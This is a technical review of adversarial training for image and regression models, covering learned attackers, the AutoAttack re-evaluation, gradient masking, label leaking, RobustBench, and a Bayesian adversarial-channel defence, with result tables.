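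*Survival of the Fittest Perturbations*, a retitled 2026 revision, replaces the earlier estimate of uncertainty with an evolutionary search. For each image, the program draws eight candidate sets of feature statistics from a Gaussian and ranks them by how far they move the classifier's prediction from its prediction on the reference. The best four determine how the Gaussian shifts and changes width, and the best two serve as training examples. The program stores each training image's Gaussian parameters so that the search can continue in the next epoch. Fixed lower limits on the widths, rather than an entropy term, keep the Gaussian from collapsing to a point. The method is not amortised, because no network predicts the distribution for a new image.

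On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained this way reached 86.8% clean accuracy and 52.0% under AutoAttack, a standard set of three white-box attacks and one black-box attack. PGD training reached 47.7%, TRADES 48.9% and the best of seven other methods 50.3%. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 and a larger network, the new method scored 37.4%, TRADES 35.0% and the best other method 36.7%. The developers made these measurements themselves, but using AutoAttack left them less freedom to choose the attacks than ADT's developers had. The comparison does not include the 2020 ADT.

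The attack distribution accounts for about half of the gain over TRADES on CIFAR-10. The evolutionary search alone raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.9% to 50.5%, and the new reference and the gradient penalty together added another 1.5 points. A poorly fitted distribution can be worse for training than a single PGD example. Accuracy fell to 43.3% with random feature statistics that ignored the attack, and to 47.9% with a distribution centred on the attacked image's statistics but with a fixed spread.

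When Dong, Qu and colleagues trained on PGD examples from ten random starting points per image, accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.4%, the same as with the evolutionary search in that experiment. But an epoch took 22.0 minutes with ten starting points and 3.2 minutes with the search. The main benefit of the learned distribution was thus shorter training time, and nothing in these figures suggests that it covered important attacks that repeated PGD had missed.

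Moving the distribution into feature space also makes the budget harder to interpret. The altered statistics need not correspond to any image within 8/255 of the original, so the classifier may train on features that no permitted attack can produce. The revision includes a theorem bounding the probability of error, but only for the sampled features, not for perturbed images. When both classifiers were trained at 8/255, the new method was more accurate than TRADES under AutoAttack at the tested budgets up to 14/255, but 0.8 points less accurate at 16/255. Combining the method with RS-FGSM, a fast form of one-step training, did not prevent RS-FGSM's known failure at larger budgets. Robust accuracy under PGD was 0% at both 10/255 and 12/255, with or without the learned distribution.

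## What stronger attacks found when these defences were re-tested

The groups that trained learned attackers mostly chose their own test attacks, including the loss, step size and number of steps. Poor choices can make PGD miss most of a classifier's errors, so the classifier looks robust when it isn't. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) removed the need for developers to make these choices by combining four attacks with fixed settings into a single test, AutoAttack. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Two of them, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, had been trained against a learned attacker, the recursive generator of Jang and colleagues.

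### Four attacks with fixed settings

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the L∞ budget. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57 and 70, and then more often. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, APGD halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far. This lets it explore the budget with large steps before searching around the most promising point with smaller ones.

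The two versions maximise different losses. The first uses the cross-entropy, whose gradient can vanish when a classifier is very confident. If a classifier gives three classes the scores 20, 0 and −5 before converting them into probabilities, and the first class is correct, the second class has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Multiplying every score by ten leaves all the classifier's decisions unchanged, but this probability drops to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD's steps do not change the input.

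The second version avoids this with the difference of logits ratio (DLR),

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example it is −20/25 = −0.8, and after the multiplication it is −200/250, which is still −0.8. It becomes positive only when the classifier errs. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant, which tries to push the image into each of nine wrong classes in turn. The choice of loss can matter a great deal. One CIFAR-10 classifier with 81.3% clean accuracy kept 79.7% under the cross-entropy version and 41.2% under the targeted DLR version.

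The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's decision, instead of the highest loss within a budget. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses only the classifier's output scores, not its gradients. It queries the classifier up to 5,000 times per image.

AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Using all four matters because a single attack can do badly on some classifiers. The cross-entropy version of APGD trailed the most successful attack by as much as 89 percentage points on one classifier. The largest gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB, and less than 12 for the targeted DLR version of APGD.

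AutoAttack uses the same settings for every classifier, so differences between its results do not depend on how hard each group searched for errors in its own defence. Each result is still only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and all four attacks may work poorly against a classifier with some unusual property. Croce and Hein therefore recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test.

### Reported and re-tested accuracy

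Of the 49 classifiers without random components in the main comparison, 48 did worse under AutoAttack than their developers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 of them and 30 points for eight. The other classifier's result differed from the reported one by 0.03 points. Its developers had tested it using PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

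The table compares Jang's classifiers with others that Croce and Hein tested. All figures are accuracies in per cent, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST.

| Training method | Data | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jang's learned generator | CIFAR-10 | 37.40 | 37.76 | 44.33 | 34.95 |
| Jang's learned generator | MNIST | 94.61 | 94.05 | 88.00 | 87.99 |
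| PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | MNIST | 89.62 | 90.57 | 88.56 | 88.50 |
| One-step attack with random start | CIFAR-10 | 46.06 | 45.90 | 53.32 | 43.21 |
| Feature scattering | CIFAR-10 | 60.6 | 64.42 | 59.12 | 36.64 |
| Adversarial interpolation | CIFAR-10 | 68.7 | 71.40 | 66.88 | 36.45 |

On CIFAR-10, Jang's classifier lost 2.5 points, slightly less than the PGD-trained one, so most of its reported robustness was real. It is nine points less robust than the PGD-trained network, but we can infer little about the two attackers from this gap because Jang's classifier is a small ResNet-20 and the other is a much larger wide residual network.

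On MNIST the drop was 6.6 points, nearly all of it from Square Attack. An attack without gradients should not beat three attacks that use them, so the classifier's gradients must have failed to lead those attacks to some errors. Square Attack was the strongest single attack on eight of the nine MNIST classifiers, which suggests that the dataset is part of the reason. But its lead over the best gradient-based attack was 5.6 points on Jang's classifier and at most 3.3 on the others. Jang's classifier had appeared five points more robust than the PGD-trained one before the re-test, but it was half a point less robust under AutoAttack.

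Jiang and colleagues combined adversarial interpolation training with their gradient-fed generator, another learned attacker, and reported 79.2% accuracy under PGD. When Croce and Hein re-tested the original method, without the generator, it lost nearly half of its reported accuracy, although APGD with the cross-entropy loss had barely reduced it. They did not test the version with the generator, but it uses the same unusual training objective, so its reported accuracy is probably a large overestimate too.

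High clean accuracy was a bad sign in this set of classifiers. Six of those trained for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 exceeded 90% on clean images, but their accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 0% to 36.5%, in every case at least 15 points below what their developers had reported. The generator-trained classifiers of Wang and Yu (91.1%) and of Baytaş and Deb (94.2%) have similar clean accuracies, and neither is among those re-tested. Robust networks are usually less accurate on clean images. In *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks average 87.5% clean accuracy, and those with a comparable ordinary network are on average 7.6 points behind it. But recent networks trained on very large numbers of extra images are both accurate and robust.

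### How one-step training hides errors

A classifier trained on one-step attacks can lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by changing its loss surface so that the single gradient step produces a harmless perturbation. The training objective does not distinguish between the two. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) identified the second outcome as a degenerate solution, in which the attack becomes weak and the classifier stays vulnerable.

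A one-dimensional example shows how this works. Let the perturbation δ range from −1 to 1, and let the loss around some image be

L(δ) = 0.1 + 0.1δ + 1.45δ² − 1.55δ³.

At the clean image the slope is +0.1, so FGSM moves to δ = 1. The loss there is 0.1, the same as on the clean image. At δ = −1 the loss is 3.0, so the classifier gives the correct class a probability of only 5%. Training on FGSM examples never includes this point. Many small steps from the clean image do little better, because they stop at a local maximum near δ = 0.66, where the loss is 0.35.

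A random starting point helps, because the gradient leads to the maximum at −1 from any start to the left of δ = −0.03. A uniformly random start therefore reaches the maximum 48% of the time, and at least one of five starts reaches it 96% of the time. At the clean image the gradient points away from the maximum, but a small shift to the left reverses it. Tramèr and colleagues found a similar effect in real networks, where a small random step before the gradient step made their one-step attack much stronger.

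To remedy this, they added perturbations computed on other, already trained networks, which the classifier cannot weaken by changing its own gradients. But Wang and Yu's version of this method gave little protection against white-box PGD, so preventing this kind of gradient masking does not by itself make a classifier robust.

In *Fast Is Better Than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) added the random start to training. Their attacker begins at a random point within the budget and takes one step slightly longer than ε. In the re-test above, a ResNet-18 trained this way came within a point of the larger PGD-trained network, so a one-step attacker can train a robust classifier.

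But they also found that this training could collapse, which they called catastrophic overfitting. If the step was too large or training went on too long, accuracy under PGD fell to almost zero within about one epoch, while accuracy under the one-step training attack stayed high. Because the collapse does not show in the training loss, they checked the classifier with PGD on a small batch of training images and stopped training when its accuracy dropped.

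Larger budgets make a collapse more likely. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results on CIFAR-100 for training with N-FGSM, which adds noise before its single step, and with ten-step PGD.

| Budget | N-FGSM | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 22.7% | 23.8% |
| 12/255 | 14.6% | 15.6% |
| 16/255 | 10.3% | 10.9% |
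| 32/255 | 0.0% | 4.1% |

For the first three budgets, one-step training lowers accuracy by about a point or less. At 32/255 it fails completely, although in the same work an added regularisation term keeps accuracy at 3.5%. A method can therefore pass a test at one budget and fail at another.

### Does the same happen with a generator?

A generator that attacks in one forward pass resembles a one-step attack, but how far the explanation applies to it has to be inferred. Unlike a one-step attack, the generator need not follow the gradient at the clean image, and its training signal comes from the attacked image.

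In the example above, suppose a generator starts at δ = 1. The slope of the loss there is −1.65, so training would decrease δ. A deterministic generator would stop at the local maximum near 0.66 and miss the much higher loss at −1. A stochastic generator would do better if its samples were spread widely enough to sometimes fall below −0.03, where the gradient points towards −1. A learned distribution can therefore be useful even if no real adversary is random, because spreading the samples makes it less likely that one misleading gradient will conceal the classifier's errors.

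A generator that receives only the gradient at the clean image is more vulnerable, because the classifier can make that gradient uninformative. Jiang's two-step attacker and the recursive generator of Jang and colleagues recompute the gradient as they build up the perturbation, which should make it harder for the classifier to do this. Jang's small drop on CIFAR-10 is consistent with that, but it is a single result from a generator that takes several passes, so it is not evidence about generators that take only one.

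An image-only generator also has a weakness that FGSM lacks. Each classifier update makes part of what the generator has learned out of date, so the classifier can evade the generator's attacks by changing faster than the generator learns, without masking its gradients. The classifier that Jiang and colleagues trained with their image-only generator kept a high clean accuracy but had almost no accuracy under PGD. This resembles the collapse of one-step training, although PGD's success means that the gradients were informative for an iterative attack. The classifier may have learned only to resist one weak generator.

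### Label leaking

An attack that uses the correct label can reveal it to the classifier. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained ImageNet classifiers on one-step attacks that used the correct label, and found that the classifiers became more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. They argued that a one-step attack changes the image in a simple, predictable way that depends on the label, so the classifier learns to recognise the change instead of the object. They called this label leaking and recommended attacks that do not use the correct label.

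In an extreme case, an attacker brightens the top left pixel in every cat image and darkens it in every dog image. A classifier that uses only this pixel is right on every attacked image. It can only guess on clean images, and it is wrong every time if an adversary swaps the two changes.

The best fixed attack in the five-point game is a milder case of label leaking, because only class 4 ever reaches point 3, so that point identifies the class. The random attack prevents this by sending class 2 there half the time. Label leaking is therefore a weakness of the attack as well as a fault of the classifier, since it lowers the conditional entropy H(Y|Z) that an optimal attacker maximises.

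Learned attackers can leak labels in the same way. A generator that receives the gradient of the loss also receives information about the label, because the loss depends on the correct class. Wang and Yu's label-only generator used the simplest possible code for the label, one fixed pattern per class. Joint training works against such a code, because once the classifier relies on the patterns, the generator can raise the loss by swapping them between classes. The classifier trained with that generator reached 37.7% accuracy under white-box PGD, so it had learned more than to recognise ten patterns. A generator that receives only noise, like Baytaş and Deb's, cannot leak the label, because its perturbations are independent of the image and its class.

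The obvious sign of label leakage is higher accuracy on attacked inputs than on clean ones, but a classifier can rely partly on leaked labels without showing this sign. A better check is to run the attack with the classifier's own prediction instead of the correct label, or to test with an attack that was not used in training.

### Warning signs

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven depended on some form of gradient masking. They broke six of these completely and one partly. They also listed results that should not occur if an attack is working properly:

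1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones, although an iterative attack can search the same budget more thoroughly.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, although the white-box attacker knows more.
3. An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images, although it could replace the image with one from another class.
4. Random sampling finds errors that the gradient-based attack has missed.
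5. A larger budget does not lead to more errors, although it includes every perturbation in the smaller one.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) expanded such checks into a longer set of guidelines. Among other things, it advises developers to run attacks until more steps make no difference, try several random starts, include attacks that don't use gradients, and design an attack for the specific defence. Baytaş and Deb's CIFAR-10 classifier fails the first of these checks because its accuracy was still falling at 100 steps.

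The second sign appeared in two of the defences that Croce and Hein broke, feature scattering and adversarial interpolation. Square Attack found more errors in both than APGD with the cross-entropy loss did. The sign was even clearer for k-winners-take-all, a defence that makes the classifier's output jump as the input changes. The best gradient-based attack reduced its accuracy to 32.3%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%. With 10,000 queries and ten restarts, Square Attack reduced it to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

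A defence can show no warning sign and still be much weaker than reported. Bilateral adversarial training, another defence in the re-test, had a reported accuracy of 58.6%. APGD with the cross-entropy loss left it at 59.1% and Square Attack left it at 64.2%, so the gradient-based attack was stronger than the black-box one, as is normal. But FAB reduced accuracy to 31.2%, and the full ensemble reduced it to 29.4%. Croce and Hein also found that researchers who had tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could still get their evaluations wrong.

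Fixed thresholds have a similar limitation. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness tests, screens classifiers for gradient masking before the main evaluation. One check uses a threshold of 0.15 for the gap between white-box and black-box results. Wang and Yu's SVHN classifier had a 16-point gap between white-box and transferred FGSM, just over such a threshold. The gap for adversarial interpolation in the table is only 4.5 points, although that defence lost far more under AutoAttack.

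### RobustBench in 2025 and 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that grew out of the AutoAttack results. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues restrict it to classifiers that generally have non-zero gradients, use no randomness when they classify an image, and do not run an optimisation loop for each input. Defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness. The rules apply to the finished classifier, so it can be trained against a learned attacker, even a stochastic one.

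The leaderboard also accepts results from attacks adapted to a particular classifier, and it ranks classifiers by the lowest accuracy anyone has found. MeanSparse, which modifies the internal features of an already trained network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. An adapted attack reduced this to 73.10% by replacing part of the network with a smoother approximation when computing gradients. RobustBench's April 2026 table therefore places MeanSparse second, behind the network it modifies, which has 73.71%. *Initial Query*, a test prompt that contains a copy of the table from about 2024, shows a larger correction for a network based on differential equations, whose accuracy fell from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% when the attacker transferred perturbations from a related network.

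Bunzel found in July 2026 that all 98 robust networks on this part of the leaderboard dated from 2018 to 2024. The top entry, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024), was trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the CIFAR-10 training set.

Some papers outside the leaderboard claim higher robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) replaces the final layer of existing networks with one that compares distances to class averages, and reports 76.4% for Bartoldson's network, up from 74.1% under the same tests. The paper acknowledges that the new layer makes gradients unreliable, so it attacks two smoother stand-ins for the classifier and also uses Square Attack. The modified network's predictions depend on the other images in the batch, which makes the result hard to compare with the leaderboard's.

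None of the ten highest entries in the May 2026 list of Croce and colleagues trains against a learned attacker. Several use generative models, but to produce extra clean images, which they then attack with the usual search procedures. The closest method to a learned attacker is LAS-AT (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), in which a second network chooses the settings of a PGD attack, such as its budget and number of steps, instead of producing the perturbation. The best network trained with LAS-AT ranks 42nd, with 57.61% robust accuracy.

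That rank understates how well the method works, because LAS-AT used no extra images. Another network with the same architecture and no extra data, trained with an ordinary attack, scores 57.14%, so the learned settings may have added about half a point. Networks of this architecture reach 64.20% with one million synthetic images and 70.69% with 50 million. Other training details differ between these entries, but the gains from more data are far larger than any gain these results show from learning the attack.

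## The Bayesian adversarial channel, 2025 to 2026

Arce and colleagues studied how a defender who does not know the attack can express that uncertainty as a probability model and train on it, whereas most groups that trained learned attackers wanted higher robust accuracy. Their framework accepts any channel, from plain noise to a learned generator, and applies to regression (predicting a number) as well as classification. They published it in October 2025, and a revision in June 2026 added a stronger baseline and tests on CIFAR-10.

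### Bayesian neural networks

Ordinary training picks a single value of θ. A Bayesian neural network instead starts with a prior distribution p(θ), which describes how plausible each value is before the network has seen any data. Training combines the prior with the data D to give a posterior distribution:

p(θ|D) ∝ p(θ) · Π_i p(y_i|x_i, θ).

To classify an input, the program draws several values of θ from the posterior and averages the resulting class probabilities. If three draws assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 to the correct class, the network's prediction for that class is 0.6, so disagreement between draws lowers its confidence.

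Some researchers hoped that this averaging alone would protect against attacks. *Robust and Bayesian Machine Learning* (AI Lab) reports a proof that a Bayesian model resists gradient-based attacks in the limit of infinite data and zero training loss. Real networks are far from this limit, and resisting gradient-based attacks does not show that a model is robust, because gradient masking also stops them. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) presents attacks that change either a Bayesian model's point prediction or its whole predictive distribution. In the MNIST experiments below, an undefended Bayesian network classified only 6% of images correctly under PGD.

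### Inferring the clean input at test time

The framework leads to two defences. The reactive defence trains the network on clean data as usual and acts only when an input x' arrives. It assumes that an attack changes the input but not the label, so the label still depends on the unseen clean input x. The defence therefore works backwards through the channel to find which clean inputs could have produced x', and averages the network's predictions over them:

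p(y|x', D) = E over θ of { E over x given x' and θ of [ p(y|x, θ) ] }.

By Bayes' rule, a candidate x is plausible if such inputs are common and the channel would readily turn them into x'. Arce and colleagues avoid building a model of clean inputs by using the training examples as the candidates. For each draw θ_s from the posterior, training example x_i gets the weight

w_si = p(x'|x_i, θ_s) / Σ_k p(x'|x_k, θ_s).

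Suppose inputs are single numbers, the candidates are 0 and 1, and the channel adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If x' is 0.4, candidate 0 gets a weight of 60% and candidate 1 gets 40%. With images, the weights are much more extreme. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel and the squared distances of two training images from x' differ by 1, their weights differ by a factor of e⁵⁰, so nearly all the weight goes to the nearest image.

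The "offline" version of this defence weights every draw θ_s equally. The "online" version treats x' as further evidence about θ and gives more weight to draws under which x' was more likely. The reactive defence is closely related to randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. It gives the same class probabilities as smoothing if the channel is Gaussian noise, all clean inputs are equally plausible beforehand, and a single value of θ replaces the posterior.

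The reactive defence has to calculate p(x'|x, θ), which has no formula for an iterative attack such as PGD. The defence is also slow. The online version took 2,470 milliseconds to classify an MNIST image with five draws of θ and 100 training images as candidates, compared with 1.6 milliseconds for the undefended network. Arce and colleagues therefore concentrate on the proactive defence.

### Averaging over the channel in training

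The proactive defence assumes that each training label comes from an attacked version of the input. The probability of the label given the clean input is then an average over the channel, and the posterior becomes

p(θ|D) ∝ p(θ) · Π_i E[ p(y_i|x'_i, θ) ], with x'_i drawn from p(x'|x_i, θ).

This needs no model of clean inputs. At test time the network processes inputs as usual, so a prediction takes no longer than it would without the defence. On MNIST, a training step on one batch took 4.7 milliseconds with a mixture channel and 2.5 milliseconds without one.

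Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a neural network. Arce and colleagues approximate it with a simpler distribution q(θ), a separate Gaussian for each parameter, and adjust q to maximise a lower bound on the log-probability of the training labels. Two applications of Jensen's inequality, which says that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, produce this bound. The first moves the logarithm inside the average over θ:

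log p(D) ≥ E over q of { Σ_i log E[ p(y_i|x'_i, θ) ] } − KL(q ‖ p(θ)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here penalises q for moving away from the prior. The remaining logarithm of an average over attacks is hard to optimise, because estimating it from a few samples gives a biased gradient. The second application moves that logarithm inside as well:

log E[ p(y_i|x'_i, θ) ] ≥ E[ log p(y_i|x'_i, θ) ].

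The surrogate objective that results is

maximise E over q of { Σ_i E[ log p(y_i|x'_i, θ) ] } − KL(q ‖ p(θ)).

Since −log p(y|x', θ) is the cross-entropy loss, this amounts to minimising the average loss on attacked inputs plus the KL penalty. Drawing θ and x' with the reparameterisation trick gives an unbiased estimate of this objective's gradient.

The surrogate is a looser bound, but it can be a better objective for robustness. Suppose a channel leaves the image clean 40% of the time and attacks it 60% of the time. A classifier gives the correct class a probability of 1 on the clean image and 0.01 on the attacked one. The exact likelihood gives a loss of −log(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.01) = 0.90, which can never exceed 0.92 however badly the classifier does under attack. The surrogate gives 0.6 × 4.61 = 2.76, and this grows without limit as the probability under attack approaches zero. In general,

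−log E[ p(y|x', θ) ] ≤ E[ −log p(y|x', θ) ] ≤ max over x' of −log p(y|x', θ),

so the surrogate is closer to the worst-case loss than the exact likelihood is.

Arce and colleagues compared the surrogate with a tighter bound, which takes the logarithm of an average over K sampled attacks. With K = 50, their MNIST networks had 83% accuracy under PGD with the surrogate and 74% with the tighter bound. They concluded that noise in the gradient matters more for training than the looseness of the bound. The example suggests that the tighter bound also does worse because it weights each sampled attack by the probability the classifier gives to the correct label, so it trains mostly on attacks the classifier already resists. But the measurements were very noisy. With K = 1 the two objectives are identical, yet the accuracies were 67% and 71%, with standard deviations of 27 and 24 points.

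Arce and colleagues also use a linear model with Gaussian noise to prove that the reactive and proactive defences generally give different predictions. For example, suppose x has variance 1, y is 2x plus noise of variance 1, and the channel adds noise of variance 1 to x to produce x'. With unlimited training data, an undefended model predicts 2x', and its mean squared error on noisy inputs is 5. The reactive defence accounts for the fact that half the variance of x' is noise and predicts x', which reduces the error to 3, the lowest possible. Maximising the exact proactive likelihood gives 1.34x' and an error of 3.24. The surrogate amounts to least squares on noisy inputs, so it also predicts x', with an error of 3.

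### Adversarial training as a limiting case

Two substitutions turn the proactive defence into ordinary adversarial training. The first replaces the channel with a point mass on the most damaging permitted input x*. An average over one point is the value at that point, so both sides of the second Jensen step equal log p(y|x*, θ) and the step does not loosen the bound.

The second replaces the posterior with its single most probable value:

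θ_MAP = argmin over θ of { Σ_i L(θ, x*_i, y_i) − log p(θ) }.

If the prior is flat, the last term is constant, and because x* is the input with the highest loss within the budget, the objective reduces to the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues. With the standard Gaussian prior that Arce and colleagues use in their experiments, −log p(θ) equals ½‖θ‖² plus a constant, so a penalty on large parameters would remain. In Bayesian terms, adversarial training assigns no uncertainty to either the attack or the classifier's parameters.

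### The learned channel

For MNIST, the learned attacker is a small convolutional network. It receives the clean image and the correct label, coded as ten numbers of which one is 1 and the others are 0. Two convolutional layers with 16 filters each process the image, and a third returns it to its original shape. A separate layer turns the label into an array of the same size, and adding the two arrays gives a mean perturbation μ for every pixel. A further convolutional layer outputs log σ for every pixel. The attacked image is

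x' = x + μ + σr,

where r is standard Gaussian noise. The version for regression is a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 128 units.

The attacker and classifier alternate updates as usual, with the attacker going first on each batch. The attacker does not receive the classifier's gradient, the input that Jiang and colleagues had found decisive.

Arce and colleagues describe no projection, norm bound or penalty on the size of the perturbation, and no entropy term. Unless the code adds a limit, the attacker can raise the loss by turning a 3 into an 8, which makes the label wrong. The size of the perturbations then depends on the learning rates, the number of steps and the limits of a small network. Even if the mean perturbation is zero, a σ of 0.07 in each of 784 pixels gives a typical L2 length of 2. The classifier may therefore train on much larger or smaller attacks than those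 in the tests, and a comparison with another channel would reflect this difference in size as well as the effect of learning the attack.

### Results on MNIST

Arce and colleagues tested all their MNIST networks with an L2 budget of 2. PGD took 50 steps, and a variant called PGD⁺ took 25 steps to raise the loss and 25 to raise the entropy of the prediction. The noisy one-step channels take one gradient step and then add Gaussian noise. The hand-built mixture is 40% clean images with slight noise and 60% noisy one-step attacks of nominal length 1, split equally among three attack objectives. The adversarial-training baseline was trained on equal numbers of clean images and one-step attacks. Accuracies are in per cent, and the last two columns give the average cross-entropy loss.

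| Training or defence | Clean | One-step | PGD | PGD⁺ | Loss, clean | Loss, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 32 | 6 | 53 | 0.12 | 16.33 |
| Adversarial training | 87 | 44 | 14 | 60 | 2.82 | 14.90 |
| Noisy one-step only | 84 | 72 | 58 | 73 | 2.90 | 5.62 |
| Noisy one-step, half clean | 96 | 81 | 67 | 84 | 0.37 | 3.56 |
| Hand-built mixture | 97 | 86 | 70 | 87 | 0.22 | 2.88 |
| Learned channel only | 59 | 54 | 47 | 55 | 9.24 | 10.70 |
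| Learned channel, half clean | 96 | 81 | 60 | 83 | 0.38 | 4.64 |
| Reactive, online | 89 | 83 | 81 | 84 | 3.46 | 4.10 |
| Reactive, offline | 87 | 80 | 77 | 85 | 10.18 | 10.71 |

The classifier trained only on the learned attacker's samples labelled just 59% of clean images correctly. Perturbations much larger than the test budget could explain this, because the classifier would have seen few recognisable digits. Label leaking could also explain it, since the attacker receives the label. Measuring the length of the perturbations and the classifier's accuracy on the attacker's samples would help separate the two explanations.

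When half of each batch was clean, accuracy rose to 96% on clean images and 60% under PGD. Arce and colleagues emphasise that this classifier did well without any assumption about the form of the attack. But the simpler noisy one-step channel reached 67% under PGD, and the hand-built mixture reached 70%. The learned channel therefore saved the designer from choosing attacks, but its accuracy was seven to ten points lower under PGD, the strongest attack in the table. The standard deviations of these accuracies are mostly one to three points, but they measure variation across three test sets. Spreads were much larger in the comparison of training objectives, which used the same mixture channel, and this suggests that repeated training could change the ranking of the channels.

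The reactive defences had the highest accuracy under PGD, although they were less accurate on clean images and far slower. Their accuracy under PGD is reliable only if the attack took into account the search for clean candidates as well as the network behind it. The offline version had a loss of 10.18 on clean images. A classifier that gives all ten digits a probability of 10% has a loss of only 2.30, so the offline version must be very confident when it is wrong. Arce and colleagues attribute the purification methods' lower clean accuracy to excessive smoothing of the predictions, but smoothing alone would bring the loss towards 2.30. Weights that concentrate on one training image would produce such confident errors.

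Another experiment tested how well the networks estimate their own uncertainty. It combined MNIST digits with Fashion-MNIST images of clothing and kept only the half of the images on which the network was most confident. The attacks were designed to make the network uncertain about digits and confident about clothes. On the retained images, the classifiers trained with the mixture and with the half-clean learned channel were the most accurate at every attack strength.

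### How strong was the baseline?

Under PGD, the adversarial-training baseline gained eight points over the undefended network, while the noisy one-step channel gained 61. Arce and colleagues treat the noisy channel as the stochastic equivalent of the baseline and take the gap as evidence for modelling the attack as a distribution. But the gap may come from the added randomness itself, because one-step training often fails without any. Wong, Rice and Kolter had already made one-step training work on CIFAR-10 by adding a random start, without modelling uncertainty about the attacker.

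The added noise also makes the training attacks larger. With a standard deviation of 0.05 per pixel, the noise has a typical L2 length of 1.4, so a one-step attack of length 1 becomes a perturbation of about 1.7, which the channel does not project back into the budget. Classifiers trained with and without noise can therefore have the same nominal ε but train on perturbations of quite different sizes.

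Arce and colleagues reply that they chose a one-step baseline for fairness, because their own channels used one-step attacks. For the 2026 revision, they also trained a baseline on multi-step PGD. It reached 95% accuracy on clean images and 15% under PGD at ε = 2, and they concluded that a stronger training attack did not change the comparison. But this baseline did much better at smaller budgets, with 77% accuracy at a budget of about 1 and 41% at 1.5. Such a steep fall would be expected if the baseline had trained at a budget near 1, in which case the test at 2 measures how well its robustness extends to larger attacks. A multi-step baseline trained at 2, with and without added noise, would better test the claim that the distribution itself helps.

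### Regression

The regression experiments used three public datasets: wine quality scores, the energy needs of buildings and Californian house prices. The table gives the root-mean-square error (lower is better) on clean data and under PGD⁺, usually the most damaging attack. Training with the learned channel again used batches that were half clean data.

| Training or defence | Wine, clean | Wine, PGD⁺ | Energy, clean | Energy, PGD⁺ | California, clean | California, PGD⁺ |
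|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 22.47 | 2.32 | 9.73 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Adversarial training | 0.76 | 8.60 | 2.41 | 8.59 | 0.31 | 3.82 |
| Hand-built mixture | 0.74 | 1.53 | 2.27 | 4.69 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| Learned channel | 0.79 | 0.96 | 2.25 | 5.91 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Reactive, online | 1.11 | 1.08 | 2.96 | 3.17 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Under attack, the learned channel had the lowest error on Wine. On Energy, the mixture did better than the learned channel, and the online reactive defence did best. On California, the learned channel did better than the mixture under attack, but its error on clean data was 65% higher than the undefended network's.

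The Wine result is less impressive than it looks, because the learned channel's error of 0.96 under PGD⁺ is slightly higher than that of a model that always predicts the average score. Such a model ignores the chemical measurements, so no attack on them can affect it. Its error is the standard deviation of the scores, which is between 0.8 and 0.9 in the public wine data.

The adversarial training baseline was weak here too. On California, its error under attack was five times that of the undefended network, and Arce and colleagues call its behaviour unstable. Outperforming it is therefore little evidence of an advantage over well-tuned adversarial training. The attack budget is also harder to interpret than for images. In a table of chemical measurements, the meaning of an L2 distance of 2 depends on each column's scaling, and some permitted changes might alter the wine's true quality.

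### CIFAR-10

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Arce and colleagues trained at a budget of 1 and tested at 2. They ran the shallower network twice, but there is no result for that network with the learned channel. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Network | Training | Clean | One-step | Multi-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | none | 89 | 45 | 44 |
| Shallow | adversarial training | 92 | 71 | 73 |
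| Shallow | mixture | 91 | 80 | 79 |
| ResNet-18 | none | 81 | 32 | 32 |
| ResNet-18 | adversarial training | 41 | 5 | 5 |
| ResNet-18 | mixture | 79 | 52 | 53 |
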